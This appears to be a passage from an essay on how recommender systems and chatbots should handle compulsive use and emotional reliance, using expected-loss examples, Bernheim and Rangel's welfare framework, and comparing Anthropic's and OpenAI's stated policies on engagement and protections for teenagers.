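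People's answers may also be wrong mostly in one direction. Suppose people with a passion always say so, but 90 per cent of those with a compulsion say the same. "I love it" is then very little evidence of a passion, and the system should keep feeding the habit when it hears that answer. Only people with a compulsion say "I wish I could stop", so that answer is conclusive. Asking is still worth about 0.28 units, all from the few who admit to a problem. If everyone with a compulsion sincerely claimed a passion, as Frankfurt's willing addict would, asking would be worth nothing.

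A milder intervention is often better than a question. The system could stop promoting chess late at night but leave it easy to find. Suppose a passionate player loses 2 units through the trouble of looking, and a compulsive player still suffers 1 of the 4 units of harm. The expected loss is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3, less than half the expected loss from either feeding or suppressing. The advantage disappears if the compulsive player searches as hard as the passionate one, or finds something worse instead. As in the gambling-site example, a recommendation sometimes has to be tempting to keep someone away from something more harmful.

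### Who bears the mistakes

Comparing expected losses gives each unit of loss the same weight, whoever suffers it. If a million people had the same record as the chess player, feeding the habit would harm 700,000 of them by 4 units each, a total of 2.8 million, and suppressing it would harm 300,000 by 10 units each, a total of 3 million. Someone who thinks large losses matter more than many smaller ones would choose to feed the habit even if the totals were reversed.

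The two groups also differ in how well they can object. A person who loses access to something they love will usually notice and complain, unless the system removed it so quietly that they never knew it was there. A person with a compulsion may not recognise it, and may defend the product that causes it. A company that counted complaints would therefore hear mostly from the people it had wrongly restricted. If it also earns money from use, it has a further reason to rate the harm of suppression at 10 and the harm of feeding at only 4. Because those numbers largely determine the outcome, there is good reason for someone other than the company to check them.

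A deeper objection to suppression is that people may be entitled to choose what harms them. A mountaineer can understand the risk of death and still go. Bernheim and Rangel's framework excludes choices that rest on a misunderstanding but keeps well-informed ones, however dangerous. The climb also meets the considered-value standard if the mountaineer would endorse it on reflection. On both views, harm alone doesn't justify interfering, but it does make it more important to check whether the person has understood the options.

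Whether the person asked for help also matters. If the chess player asks at noon for a midnight curfew and the system enforces it, the system is carrying out a request, even if the player is furious at one in the morning. Imposing the same curfew unasked substitutes the system's judgement for the player's. But the player's demand at one in the morning to lift the curfew is also a request, and holding to the earlier one assumes that the player judged better at noon. A short delay before the curfew can be lifted relies less on that assumption, because the player can still play on after the wait.

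Sometimes almost all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia or very young children. Bernheim and Rangel allow for paternalism here, and suggest using the choices of people who are similar in other ways but whose decision-making works properly. They add that when someone having a paralysing anxiety attack may be unable to choose well, we should ask what a person with sound judgement would choose if they felt that bad. It would be wrong to use a calm person's choice, because a calm person doesn't feel the panic.

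### When a craving points to a need

The same qualification applies to addiction. A healthy adult with no history of drug use would refuse heroin, but that is little evidence of what would help a person in withdrawal. Someone with sound judgement who felt that ill would want relief quickly, though they might seek it from a doctor instead of buying heroin. The craving can therefore be good evidence that something is wrong, even if it is a poor guide to the remedy.

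Choices made in the moment may contain information that calmer choices lack. Bernheim and Rangel point out that people might appreciate a need best when it is immediate and concrete. A smoker who plans the week on Sunday may forget how lonely Thursday evenings are. The woman with the dial had her electrode for chronic pain, so a doctor who removed it because she overused it would have had to treat the pain some other way.

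A system that discards a craving can also discard the need behind it. Suppose it gives a person's late-night scrolling a weight of 10, of which 4 comes from wanting company. Blocking the feed removes all 10 from the system's plans and leaves the person alone with nothing to do. The system could instead check whether the person scrolls less on evenings with friends. If the scrolling falls by about as much as company would explain, that is evidence that loneliness causes part of it. But the person may have scrolled less only because they were busy, so it would help to compare those evenings with evenings at the gym.

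If the need is real, the system should help to meet it in a way the person would endorse. This is hard for a chatbot that can offer company itself, because its conversations might relieve loneliness for an evening but also leave the person less inclined to ring a friend. Its developer then has to decide how much reliance on the chatbot is too much.

### What developers say about engagement and reliance

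Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants its Claude models to have, says that acceptable forms of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection". This is very close to the considered-value standard. For example, relying on Claude for a piece of code is fine if the person doesn't want to learn how to write it, but not if they have said they want to improve. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, the document recommends giving that support while showing that it matters for the person to have other sources of it.

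The same document says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the value they get and not out of compulsion. To guard against the opposite error, it also says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, avoid assuming too much about what they "really" want, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. This resembles the decision to ask first, with the model left to judge how much of a burden the question would be.

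OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's commitment to optimising responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" is sensible, since an hour spent learning calculus is also time on site. But someone has to decide which hours are beneficial, and the description gives no test for this, whereas Anthropic's phrase about reflection does.

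OpenAI puts more emphasis on explicit rules about who decides. A small set of hard rules holds whatever the user says, and a larger set of defaults applies until a user or developer changes it. The company says it doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to follow according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

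According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to discourage users from becoming exclusively attached to it, and clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment. Medical opinion therefore partly determines what counts as good for the user, as it would for the user with an eating disorder in Stray and colleagues' example.

Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot for three hours every night and says it is the best part of his day. Under Anthropic's wording, the model should keep him company, take an interest in the other people in his life, and consider whether he would endorse the habit on reflection. Under OpenAI's approach, it should not try to prolong the conversations for their own sake, and should discourage him from relying only on the chatbot. The two would probably lead to similar replies. Neither company specifies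 how likely or serious a problem must be before the model should start to discourage him, so the response depends heavily on how each company trains its models to recognise a problem. Both approaches are also statements of intent, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully match the Model Spec.

Both companies leave adults a good deal of freedom, but OpenAI is more protective of teenagers. The Model Spec adds safeguards for users under 18, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an update on 18 August clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for them. A 16-year-old who talked to a chatbot for three hours every night might value it as sincerely as the widower does. The case for a stricter rule is that teenagers have less experience of what else they might come to value, though a lonely teenager may need the company just as much.
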